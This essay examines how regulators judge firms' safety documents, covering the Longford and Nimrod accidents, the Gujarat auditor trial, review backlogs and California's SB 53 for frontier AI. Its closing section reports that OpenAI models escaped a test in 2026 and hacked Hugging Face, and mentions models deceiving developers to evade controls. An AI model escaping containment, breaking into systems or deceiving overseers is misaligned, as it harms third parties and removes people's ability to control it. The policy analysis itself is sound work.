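An invented example shows how much a regulator can learn about competence by examining documents. In an industry of 1,000 firms, 700 are competent. An examiner checks every firm's document and passes 90% of the competent firms (630) and 30% of the incompetent ones (90). The probability that a firm is competent is 70% before the examination, about 88% (630/720) if it passes and 25% if it fails.

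The odds of competence after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates. Here the odds start at 7 to 3 and the ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds after a pass are 21 to 3.

If the examiner has time for only 50 of the 1,000 firms and picks them at random, about 14 fail. The other 986 have no adverse finding against them, nearly always because the examiner never checked them, and a firm picked from this group has about a 71% chance of being competent. A firm that the examiner checked and passed still has an 88% chance of being competent, but outsiders can use this only if the regulator publishes which firms it has examined.

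| Share of firms examined | Share of incompetent firms the examiner would pass | Chance that a firm with no adverse finding is competent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 30% | 77% |
| All | 80% | 72% |
| All | 30% | 88% |
| All | 10% | 95% |

The examiner passes 90% of competent firms in every row. With 5% coverage, even a perfect examiner would raise the figure only to 71%. With full coverage, an examiner who passes most incompetent firms hardly does better.

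Whether firms must keep, submit or get approval for their documents matters much less than how many firms are examined and how well the examiner can tell good firms from bad. If the law requires acceptance, an official examines every firm's document, but the result still depends on how well the official can judge a firm from it. Under PSM, OSHA's 1,000-hour inspections probably separated good refineries from bad ones better than reading a report could, but OSHA could carry out only a few.

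A refusal rate alone doesn't show that an examiner can identify the less competent firms. The examiner in the example fails 28% of firms, but an examiner who drew lots could fail the same share, and a pass would then be no evidence of competence. NOPSEMA's refusals show that its staff don't approve safety cases automatically, but an outsider would also need to know whether the refused cases came from the worse operators. In Britain, sites with the weakest early safety reports often turned out to be in better condition than the reports suggested, so the assessors were partly grading how well firms wrote.

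Real firms also adapt to the examiner. Once consultants have learned what an examiner looks for, they can sell that knowledge to any firm. If that doubled the pass rate of incompetent firms to 60%, a firm that passed would have a 78% probability of being competent. A second pass would raise the original 88% to 95% if the examiner made a fresh and independent check, but would add almost nothing if the examiner read the same document and trusted the same claims. In a young industry where only 30% of firms are competent, the original examiner's pass would raise the probability to just 56%.

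Nobody has measured these pass rates for safety cases or hazard analyses, because there is no independent list of which firms are competent. The evidence comes mostly from accidents at firms whose documents someone had judged adequate.

### The audit at Longford

On 25 September 1998, pumps tripped at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, and hot oil stopped flowing through part of the plant. Cold liquids kept flowing and made a heat exchanger so cold that its metal turned brittle. It fractured when the hot oil returned. The explosions and fire killed two employees and injured eight, and Victoria did not regain its full gas supply until 14 October, according to The Chemical Engineer's *20 years on from Australia’s infamous gas explosion* (2018).

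Esso ran the plant under an elaborate safety management system that its parent company, Exxon, used around the world. About six months before the explosion, an Exxon team had audited the system and praised it. *Lessons from Longford* (Hopkins, 2000) lists deficient auditing among the causes of the explosion, along with ignored warning signs and poor communication. Hopkins, a sociologist, had been an expert witness at the Royal Commission into the accident.

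The faults were obvious. Esso had planned a formal hazard study of the plant but never carried it out. It had reorganised its staff without following its own procedure for managing change. Operators did not know how dangerous it was to lose the hot oil, and staff had not reported earlier upsets, including one in which equipment became abnormally cold. The Royal Commission also heard that the management system had become an end in itself, so people mistook improvements in the system for improvements in safety.

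An auditor who asked for the plant's hazard study would have discovered that there wasn't one. Asking a few operators what would happen if the hot oil stopped would have revealed a worse problem, which was that they didn't know. The Exxon team had much better access than any official who reads a report in an office, yet Esso's directors still learned very little from its praise. The auditors were also judging a system that their own company had designed, so a favourable report was likely whatever the plant's condition.

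But accident histories need some caution. Hopkins (2003) pointed out in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* that the parties at the Royal Commission picked out different causes according to their own interests, their concern with prevention, or questions of legal liability. A writer interested in audits will likewise notice the audit's role. We also seldom hear about praised systems that weren't followed by explosions, so we can't infer from Longford how often auditors miss something this basic.

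Research on routine audits gives some reason to think Longford was not an isolated case. In their 2024 article *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined the corrections that safety auditors had demanded. Most of the corrections were to documents, and few dealt with a serious hazard. A firm that is good at paperwork would do well in audits like these whether or not it was good at anything else.

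### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees, a hazard that had been in the design since the 1960s.

The Ministry of Defence acquired a safety case for its Nimrod fleet shortly before one of the aircraft was lost to a fire. According to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2005. The ministry's Nimrod team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified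 the fire risk and prevented the loss.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with, and the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel ran close to hot pipes.

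The document rested on the assumption that the aircraft was safe, so it would have been much the same for a dangerous one. By the test above, it was almost worthless as evidence. The list of hazards was more useful, because anyone who asked how many entries were still open would have had good reason not to sign.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote them in back offices and might never have seen the type of aircraft they were describing. Sometimes their secretaries prepared the document from a standard format. The safety cases described old aircraft as designed, without accounting for decades of wear. Auditors then checked that the writers had followed the process, but seldom asked whether the argument was right.

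Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, heard similar evidence about railways in his later inquiry into the train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another inspector thought safety cases written by outside consultants were completely ineffective, because the people who did the work had no part in them.

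In a statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. He had wanted the military to write its own documents, give front-line crews and engineers a major role in writing them, keep them short, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### Leveson's objection, and the replies

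Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose letter Bresland read to the Chemical Safety Board, thinks the problem lies in asking people to argue that a system is safe. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from the same year, she argues that someone can always construct such an argument and find evidence for it, whether the system is safe or not. People who set out to prove a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias, and it does not require dishonesty. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify anything on the basis of a safety case of this kind.

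The alternative is to look for ways a system could cause harm. Leveson describes an assessment that looked for ways an American missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. The analysts found so many that the government delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. A team whose job was to argue that the system was safe might have done no more than list its reliable components.

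This is an impressive result, though Leveson developed the method and the comparison was with older hazard analysis techniques, not with safety cases. A firm could use the method and include the results in a safety case.

Leveson's slides also overstate the safety case's role in the loss of the Nimrod. According to them, the inquiry placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors that led to the loss, starting with the design of the aircraft. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

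Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil for HSE in the 1990s and later designed the Australian regulator that became NOPSEMA, has published the fullest reply. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and argues that this is why British and Australian law has a regulator challenge the document. The author's bias matters less if a skilled reader is paid to find flaws. He adds that detailed rules have the same weakness, since a firm that follows them may also assume that it is safe. He thinks Leveson's paper gives too much attention to Nimrod, a badly flawed example, and too little to the regulator.

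The argument is sound but limited. It makes the value of a safety case depend almost entirely on how well it is challenged, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent the sign-off. Wilkinson also helped build the British and Australian regimes, so he knows them well and has a stake in their reputation.

Wilkinson's evidence of benefits comes mainly from a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, nobody had thought about the operation in such a structured way before. The findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits. People who have spent months on a safety case may well believe that it helped, and they may be right, but their belief is weak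 evidence that accidents became less likely.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that these documents work. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write a safety case only once a system is finished, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Some defenders of safety cases would change how they are written. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which responds to both Haddon-Cave and Leveson, proposes that a good case should also examine why the system might be unsafe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had earlier advised writers to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and to identify where more work is needed. Kelly also wanted one person to build the argument and another with different skills to attack it.

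These changes would make the document better evidence, because an incompetent firm finds it hard to describe weaknesses it doesn't know about. For example, Chevron's metallurgists could have written a candid page about the refinery's corrosion inspections, which a company without metallurgists could not have done. The effect would weaken once firms learned that examiners like candour, since any firm can admit to a harmless weakness, and it would disappear if examiners punished every admission.

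### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Firms usually pick and pay their outside auditors, so an auditor who finds many problems may lose the customer. Economists tested how much this matters in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. They had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But the factories hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the study's trial, regulators, auditors and factories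 all agreed that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the laboratory work it was supposed to include, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
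| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |
| How far audits overstated the share of readings within the limits | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

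The researchers got the last figure for the old system by having engineers recheck a sample of those plants near the end of the trial, without telling the auditors.

The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially bad. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, while 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Ordinary day-to-day variation in emissions would not put so many readings in the same narrow range.

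These numbers allow a rough version of the calculation that can't be done for safety documents. If 41 of every 100 plants actually complied and auditors passed 93, they must have passed at least 52 of the 59 violators, or 88%. A clean audit therefore raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%. The regulator hardly looked at the reports, which was reasonable given how little they showed.

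Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back, although the share of plants within the limits did not rise significantly. The regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for the worst violators, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. More honest reports might have changed little without a regulator prepared to act on them.

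The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at plants under the new system when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Even with rechecks, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants choose their own auditors. Assigning auditors isn't enough either, because a plant can bribe the one it is given if nobody rechecks the work.

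The trial is evidence against rules meant to make auditors independent while the firm still selects and pays them. Gujarat already limited repeat business and threatened auditors with decertification, yet its audits were nearly useless. However the EPA's dispute over when former auditors may take jobs with the firm is settled, the firm will still select and pay its auditors. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a list, collect the fees itself, and send someone else to repeat part of the work.

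Rechecking audits would be harder for safety management. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two experienced engineers may disagree about whether a hazard analysis is adequate, and no measurement can settle it. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the recheck, they might learn to write what most auditors write. Rechecks are better suited to factual claims, such as whether a valve has a lock on it or an operator has had the training on record. The trial also involved only small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles, in one Indian state. An auditor for a large oil company might have more to lose from a scandal, but also a much bigger customer to please.

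### Why accident rates can't rank the models

It is hard to judge these models by comparing accidents under each one. Leveson's 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that the paper gave no source and that the North Sea data did not support the claim, but he accepted that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from everything else. Countries that treat documents differently also differ in their penalties, inspectors, unions, weather and the age of their equipment. Offshore platforms and refineries differ in most of these ways too, and in many others. Minor injuries are common enough to compare, but they don't track the risk of a major accident, and major accidents are too rare. If one regime averaged two disasters per decade and a better one averaged one, there would still be about a 39% chance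 that the better regime had at least as many disasters as the worse one in any given decade. The British series that Wilkinson cites also starts in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after the change. A government could learn more by introducing a new requirement at randomly chosen sites first, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and measuring something more frequent than disasters, such as leaks or overdue repairs.

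### Evidence that is hard to fake

Until somebody does this, the best a regulator can do is ask for evidence that an incompetent firm would struggle to produce. Claims about a particular site are a start. Nobody can disprove a firm's claim that it is committed to maintaining its safety equipment, but if the firm writes that a named valve closes within ten seconds and that a technician tested it in March, an inspector can ask for the test record and time the valve.

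Raw records, like the start-up form at Geismar, are better evidence of competence than summaries because people make them for other purposes and rarely tidy them up. The regulator should choose which records to see, since almost any firm can find one well-run job to show.

Interviews take little effort and reveal a surprising amount. A document can describe a procedure that nobody follows, but it is hard to coach everyone who is supposed to follow it. A few conversations at RAF Kinloss would have shown that the engineers had never heard of the Nimrod safety case. Managers should not be in the room, because workers may not want to criticise their employer in front of them.

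Unannounced checks make it harder for firms to prepare. In Gujarat, even plants under the new system knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters just for that day, but they didn't know when the engineers would come to recheck. The checks don't have to cover everything, as long as the firm can't predict which claims the inspector will pick.

Penalties for false statements work only together with such checks. If a lie is worth *G* to a firm, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, the firm gains from lying whenever *G* > *pF*. To deter lying, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain if the chance of detection is 5%, or five times the gain if it is 20%. No penalty deters a firm that believes its false statement is true, as Williams apparently did about its second reboiler. Heavy penalties may also lead lawyers to make every sentence too vague to be false,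 which is another reason to insist on specific claims.

Promises to fix things become useful evidence as time passes. A firm that lists its known weaknesses, with a deadline and a responsible person for each, gives the regulator something to check every few months. Competent firms miss deadlines too, but they can usually explain why and what protects people in the meantime. Someone independent also has to inspect the equipment to confirm each repair, because a tracking system can be wrong, as Williams's was.

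## What does review before operation cost?

Officials need time to read safety documents, interview workers and check claims on site. If a firm can't start operating until they finish, it also loses what it would have earned in the meantime.

### Hours and fees

HSE needs 100 to 300 hours to assess a typical new offshore safety case, according to the Chemical Safety Board. HSE planned to assess 100 offshore cases in 2013 and 2014. Even if all of them had been new, the work would have taken only five to fifteen people a year, though they would have needed substantial experience of the oil and gas industry.

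Inspection takes longer. Each of Britain's ten or so refineries had 80 to 150 days of planned inspection a year, from a team that included specialists in process safety, machinery, electrical systems and human error. The safety report for a large site on land also takes a lot of work. *Charging into COMAH* (Scott, 2000) describes one that was due in four volumes, and HSE planned to spend about 40 days assessing the first.

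British firms pay for most of this work by the hour. HSE (2026) charges £218 an hour at COMAH sites. The offshore rate is £332, according to CC Consulting's *HSE Cost Recovery Rate Increase (from April 2026)* (2026). The table applies these rates to the older workloads, assuming eight-hour days.

| Work | Time | Fee at 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a new offshore safety case | 100 to 300 hours | £33,000 to £100,000 |
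| Assessing the first volume of a very large site's safety report | 40 days | About £70,000 |
| Inspecting a refinery for a year | 80 to 150 days | £140,000 to £260,000 |

The UK government's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013) put the average COMAH bill for chemical manufacturers and warehouses at £17,500 in 2011/12, including inspections and investigations. These bills totalled £3.5 million, or about 0.04% of what the chemical industry added to the economy in a year. Half of all COMAH sites other than refineries had bills below £5,000.

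Firms complained about the fees anyway, partly because they couldn't predict them. One company's bill rose from £20,000 a year to £120,000. Others had to pay for a new inspector to read the notes on their site. Some in the industry said firms were becoming reluctant to ask inspectors for advice, because the regulator might charge for the answer and then for an inspection to check whether they had followed it. Hourly fees therefore weaken one argument for early review, that experienced officials can act much like free consultants.

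The fees also leave out what firms spend writing the documents. The UK government's review gives no total for this, but one responding firm called consultants a hidden cost. The Nimrod safety case cost more than HSE would charge to assess most offshore cases.

### A queue of 3,120 security plans

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security began using the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to regulate chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Each high-risk plant had to submit a security plan that met up to 18 standards, from fences to computer security. Officials would review the plan, visit the plant and approve the plan, and only then begin regular inspections to check whether the plant was following it.

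By November 2011 the reviewers had not approved a single plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined why in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013). The standards were meant to let firms choose their own security measures, but reviewers had no guidance on how to judge those choices and treated the standards as fixed criteria. A second review procedure passed each plan from one specialist to the next and finally to a single quality reviewer, who couldn't keep up. Even if a specialist found a fault early, the others still read the rest of the plan before anyone sent it back.

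The department had devoted about $442 million to the whole programme by the end of the 2012 financial year and had approved 18 plans by December 2012, so money was probably not the main problem. It had also struggled to hire people with the right skills.

From July 2012, the specialists all read each plan at the same time. They returned a faulty plan immediately and sent an inspector to help the plant correct it. They also left some questions for the visit instead of insisting on a perfect plan beforehand. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month. GAO calculated that approving the roughly 3,120 waiting plans would take seven to nine years, not counting about 900 plants that did not yet have a final risk ranking.

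The queue shrank much faster than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2014) reports that officials had approved only 362 plans by November 2013, covering about 8% of the regulated plants. By April 2015 only about 900 plans still needed approval, and GAO (2015) expected officials to finish them within 9 to 12 months, which implies 75 to 100 approvals a month. Reorganising the work evidently helped a lot. The approval figures don't show whether reviewers read the later plans as carefully as the earlier ones.

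Officials also sorted the plants into four tiers by risk and planned to finish the top two first. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers if the ranking is sound. GAO found that the department had based its ranking mainly on how many people an attack could kill or injure. The ranking left out economic damage and how easy each plant would be to attack, so reviewers may have spent their first months on plants that weren't the riskiest.

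The plants kept operating while they waited for approval, so the delay cost them little, but their neighbours lived for years beside sites whose security officials had not approved.

### Building work that has to wait

Britain's Building Safety Regulator had a similar queue, but its applicants could not start work while they waited. Parliament created the regulator after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. Since October 2023 it has controlled building work in England on blocks of flats, hospitals and care homes that are at least seven storeys or 18 metres high. Builders need its approval before they start, at a stage called gateway 2, which a witness described to a House of Lords committee as a "hard stop" (UK Parliament).

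The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work to an existing one. *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025) reports that the Lords committee heard repeated complaints of decisions that took more than nine months. A speech in Parliament quoted Andy Roe, the regulator's chairman, on a process "designed in good faith that does not work" (Hansard, 2025).

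Some of the people waiting lived in buildings with dangerous cladding, the material that had spread the fire at Grenfell. The approval rule was meant to prevent another such fire, but slow approvals delayed the cladding's removal. The committee found that these delays kept residents in the buildings longer and raised leaseholders' costs (FIA's *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025)).

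The Building Safety Regulator has since become faster. Its *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives results for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026.

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time to a decision | Approved | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 of 42 | 183 |
| Repairs such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 113 of 122 | 292 |
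| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 199 of 218 | 1,116 |

A year earlier, decisions on repairs had taken 44 weeks. Old cases still push up the median. The regulator says it decides repair applications made in 2026 within 22 to 26 weeks, about three times the legal limit.

The backlog of refurbishment applications is worse than their median suggests. The regulator received 470 in those 12 weeks and decided 218, so the queue grew unless many applicants withdrew. At that rate, it would need more than a year to clear the open cases even if no new ones arrived. It plans to assign more staff to these cases.

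The approval rate for repairs has risen from 32% to 93%. Builders may have learned to write better applications, or the regulator may have become more lenient, and the figures don't show which. The Lords committee had criticised the regulator for unclear guidance (The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025)), so some of the early refusals probably went to applicants who did not know what it required. The regulator intends to publish data on investigations and enforcement. If the data cover what inspectors find on approved sites, outsiders will be better able to judge whether the approvals were sound.

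The regulator is only one cause of delay in housebuilding. Builders had not yet started on 24,833 homes that it had already approved. The regulator also does not control when applications arrive. New-building applications rose from 17 in July to 64 in September 2026 because builders wanted to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October, then fell to six in October.

### Who pays for a slow regulator

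The law sets what a firm may do while it waits for the regulator's decision, and so determines who bears most of the cost if that decision is slow.

| Situation | If no answer comes | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new British offshore well | Drilling may start after 21 days | Workers and the public, if nobody studied the notice |
| Existing plant under CFATS | It keeps operating | Its neighbours |
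| New upper-tier chemical site in Britain | It can't start | The operator and its customers |
| New Australian offshore facility | It can't start, even after the regulator's deadline | The operator and its customers |
| New block of flats in England | Work can't start | The builder and people who need homes |
| Cladding repair in England | Work can't start | The residents and leaseholders |

Suppose, for illustration, that a review would find a serious fault in 5% of new plants, and that a plant with such a fault causes an expected £1 million of harm for every week it runs. Letting a new plant run before its review then causes £50,000 of harm a week on average, so the plant should wait only if keeping it idle costs society less than that.

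Each extra week of review adds the same cost under either rule, so a slow regulator doesn't by itself justify switching from one to the other. Waiting becomes more attractive if a fault would be hard to correct later, as with a tower that has too few staircases.

Delaying a cladding repair is different because it prolongs a danger that residents already face. A law could make firms wait for review before they add a hazard, but let them start a repair unless the regulator objects within a few weeks. Repairs can also go wrong, so someone would still have to check the work afterwards.

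Legislators often respond to delay by setting deadlines. HSE aims to reply within four months to a revised safety report, or six if the changes are larger, and within 12 months to a new one. But the Building Safety Regulator had deadlines in law and missed them for years. A law could let a firm start once the deadline has passed, which would press officials to decide. It would also let unread plans through whenever the queue grew too long, and officials might refuse doubtful applications on the last day to avoid that. A deadline helps most if the regulator already has enough staff to meet it and needs a reason to set priorities.

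Fees could pay for more staff, but regulators can't always recruit them. The British authority for chemical sites had long-standing vacancies for specialists such as mechanical engineers, although it charges firms for the specialists' time.

### Writing for the examiner

Scott describes a company that finished building a chemical storage site in 1999 and needed HSE's conclusions on its safety report before it could start operating. The report lacked much of the basic information, so each assessor asked for more, and the company hired consultants and replied with large batches of documents. Within a couple of weeks these were far larger than the original report, and the company was paying HSE by the hour to read them. Scott thought that in the rush the company had lost sight of the report's purpose of connecting each hazard with the measures that controlled it.

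The assessors concluded that the report's argument was inadequate. The company could legally start operating as soon as it received this conclusion, so HSE timed its site inspections to coincide with the letter that gave it. The inspectors found that the worst faults were in the report rather than the plant, and the company started up.

Firms told the UK government's 2013 review that a safety report could become an end in itself and distract people from other safety work. Some felt that assessors asked them to prove a negative and that nobody could tell them when they had done enough. The review received only 19 written submissions, and its summary deliberately concentrated on problems, so it can't show how common these problems were. Many of the same firms praised their inspectors.

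Regulators have tried to solve this by talking to firms earlier. HSE meets an operator at least six months before a revised report is due to discuss issues left unresolved by the last assessment. The Building Safety Regulator now checks applications for completeness at the start and has warned that it will reject clearly poor ones. Both steps save time, but a regulator that helps a firm write its document will learn less from it about what the firm can do alone.

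One firm suggested a template and a shorter report. These changes would make the report less work to write and read, but a template is easy to fill in without thinking, as happened when oil spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there.

### Changes that would reopen a review

Some British chemical companies told the review that they had postponed improvements because of the fees. Others kept their stocks below the thresholds to avoid COMAH, and some small trade associations advised members not to expand into its scope. Keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site usually makes the site safer, but putting off the replacement of old equipment can make it more dangerous.

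Regulators usually limit this burden by reviewing only significant changes. Offshore operators in Britain need a new acceptance only for a material change. Builders of higher-risk buildings in England need approval before making a "major" change to approved plans, but only have to notify the regulator of a smaller "notifiable" one (*Manage a building control application for a higher-risk building* (2026)).

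The Lords committee proposed removing smaller works from the regulator's approval process. Internal refurbishments make up 54% of its gateway 2 decisions, so this could free a lot of staff for new buildings and cladding. But small jobs can also create serious risks. For example, a plumber who cuts a hole through a fire-resistant wall can let a fire spread between flats.

Sorting changes by importance also relies on the firm to recognise the important ones, which Williams failed to do at Geismar. A regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting a random sample of the changes that firms classed as minor. American nuclear operators already keep written evaluations of the changes they make without approval, and inspectors can check these evaluations.

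### Approval as a defence

BP's approved spill plan did not protect it from fines and compensation claims, but approval has protected firms in other industries. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not sue under state law over the safety of a heart catheter that had burst, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale. In 1996 the court had allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market through a shorter review, in which officials checked mainly that it resembled an existing device. The full review took officials an average of 1,200 hours and the shorter one about 20.

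These rulings show that a legislature can give approved firms legal protection, perhaps without meaning to. A patient injured by a fully reviewed device may have no one to claim compensation from, even if the reviewers missed the fault. The rulings depended on the wording of an American law on medical devices, so they don't show how a court would treat an approved safety case.

Australia's offshore regulations guard against this by keeping the firm's other duties in place after acceptance. In Britain, HSE reminds operators of chemical sites that inspectors check only a sample and that the operator remains responsible for the rest.

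Publishing the regulator's conclusions makes it harder for a firm to exaggerate them in public. When Scott wrote, the authority's letter to each operator went on a public register with the safety report. In a 14-page letter, the authority told the storage company to correct the faults in its report, so anyone who read the letter would have known that the authority was not praising the company by letting it start.

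## What do AI laws require developers to file, and who checks it?

No frontier AI law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get official approval of its safety documents before releasing a model. China does require approval before a company opens a chatbot to the public, but its officials mainly test what the chatbot says.

The American and European laws require two main documents. A frontier safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A model report applies the framework to one model and gives the evidence for releasing it. The laws use various names for these documents. Several developers published versions of both before any law required them.

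### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later adjustments. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

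The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards, and a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it uses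 none.

The company doesn't have to send the framework to any official, and no official has to judge it. The company must review it every year and can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company could therefore, in principle, relax a safeguard and release a model before the public learned of the change.

By the time a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved in them. The report can be part of a system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a new model. The full assessments stay with the company. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

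A model can do harm before its release, while the developer's own staff and software are using it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must send these confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the law does not require it to review or answer the summaries, and developers can continue internal use without waiting for a reply.

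### What happens if a developer lies

Officials don't have to check the documents, but SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A company that was honestly wrong about a safeguard, as Williams was about its second reboiler, would break this rule only if its belief was unreasonable.

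The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If the chance of detection were 20%, the maximum fine would deter only lies worth less than $200,000 to the company. The smallest company in this class takes in that much in under four hours. But several false statements could count as several violations, and a public lawsuit might hurt a developer more than the fine.

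A large developer can face the same penalty for breaking its own framework, so it is bound by what it wrote, much as British offshore operators are. Like them, it has a reason to promise little, and no regulator reviews its promises beforehand to object if they are too vague.

SB 53 creates no inspectors and gives no official a specific right to enter a company or test a model. It relies partly on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish staff who manage safety risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. This could work well in a company whose engineers know more than its published documents contain, as Chevron's metallurgists did, but only if someone recognises the problem and is willing to report it.

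SB 53 is closest to the submission model, although developers publish most of the required material rather than filing it with the government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The text of the law does much more to establish that trust than to provide for verification. The report also says California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating and assessing AI.

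### An escape that the law did not cover

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

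The definitions in the law suggest why it fell short. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside these definitions.

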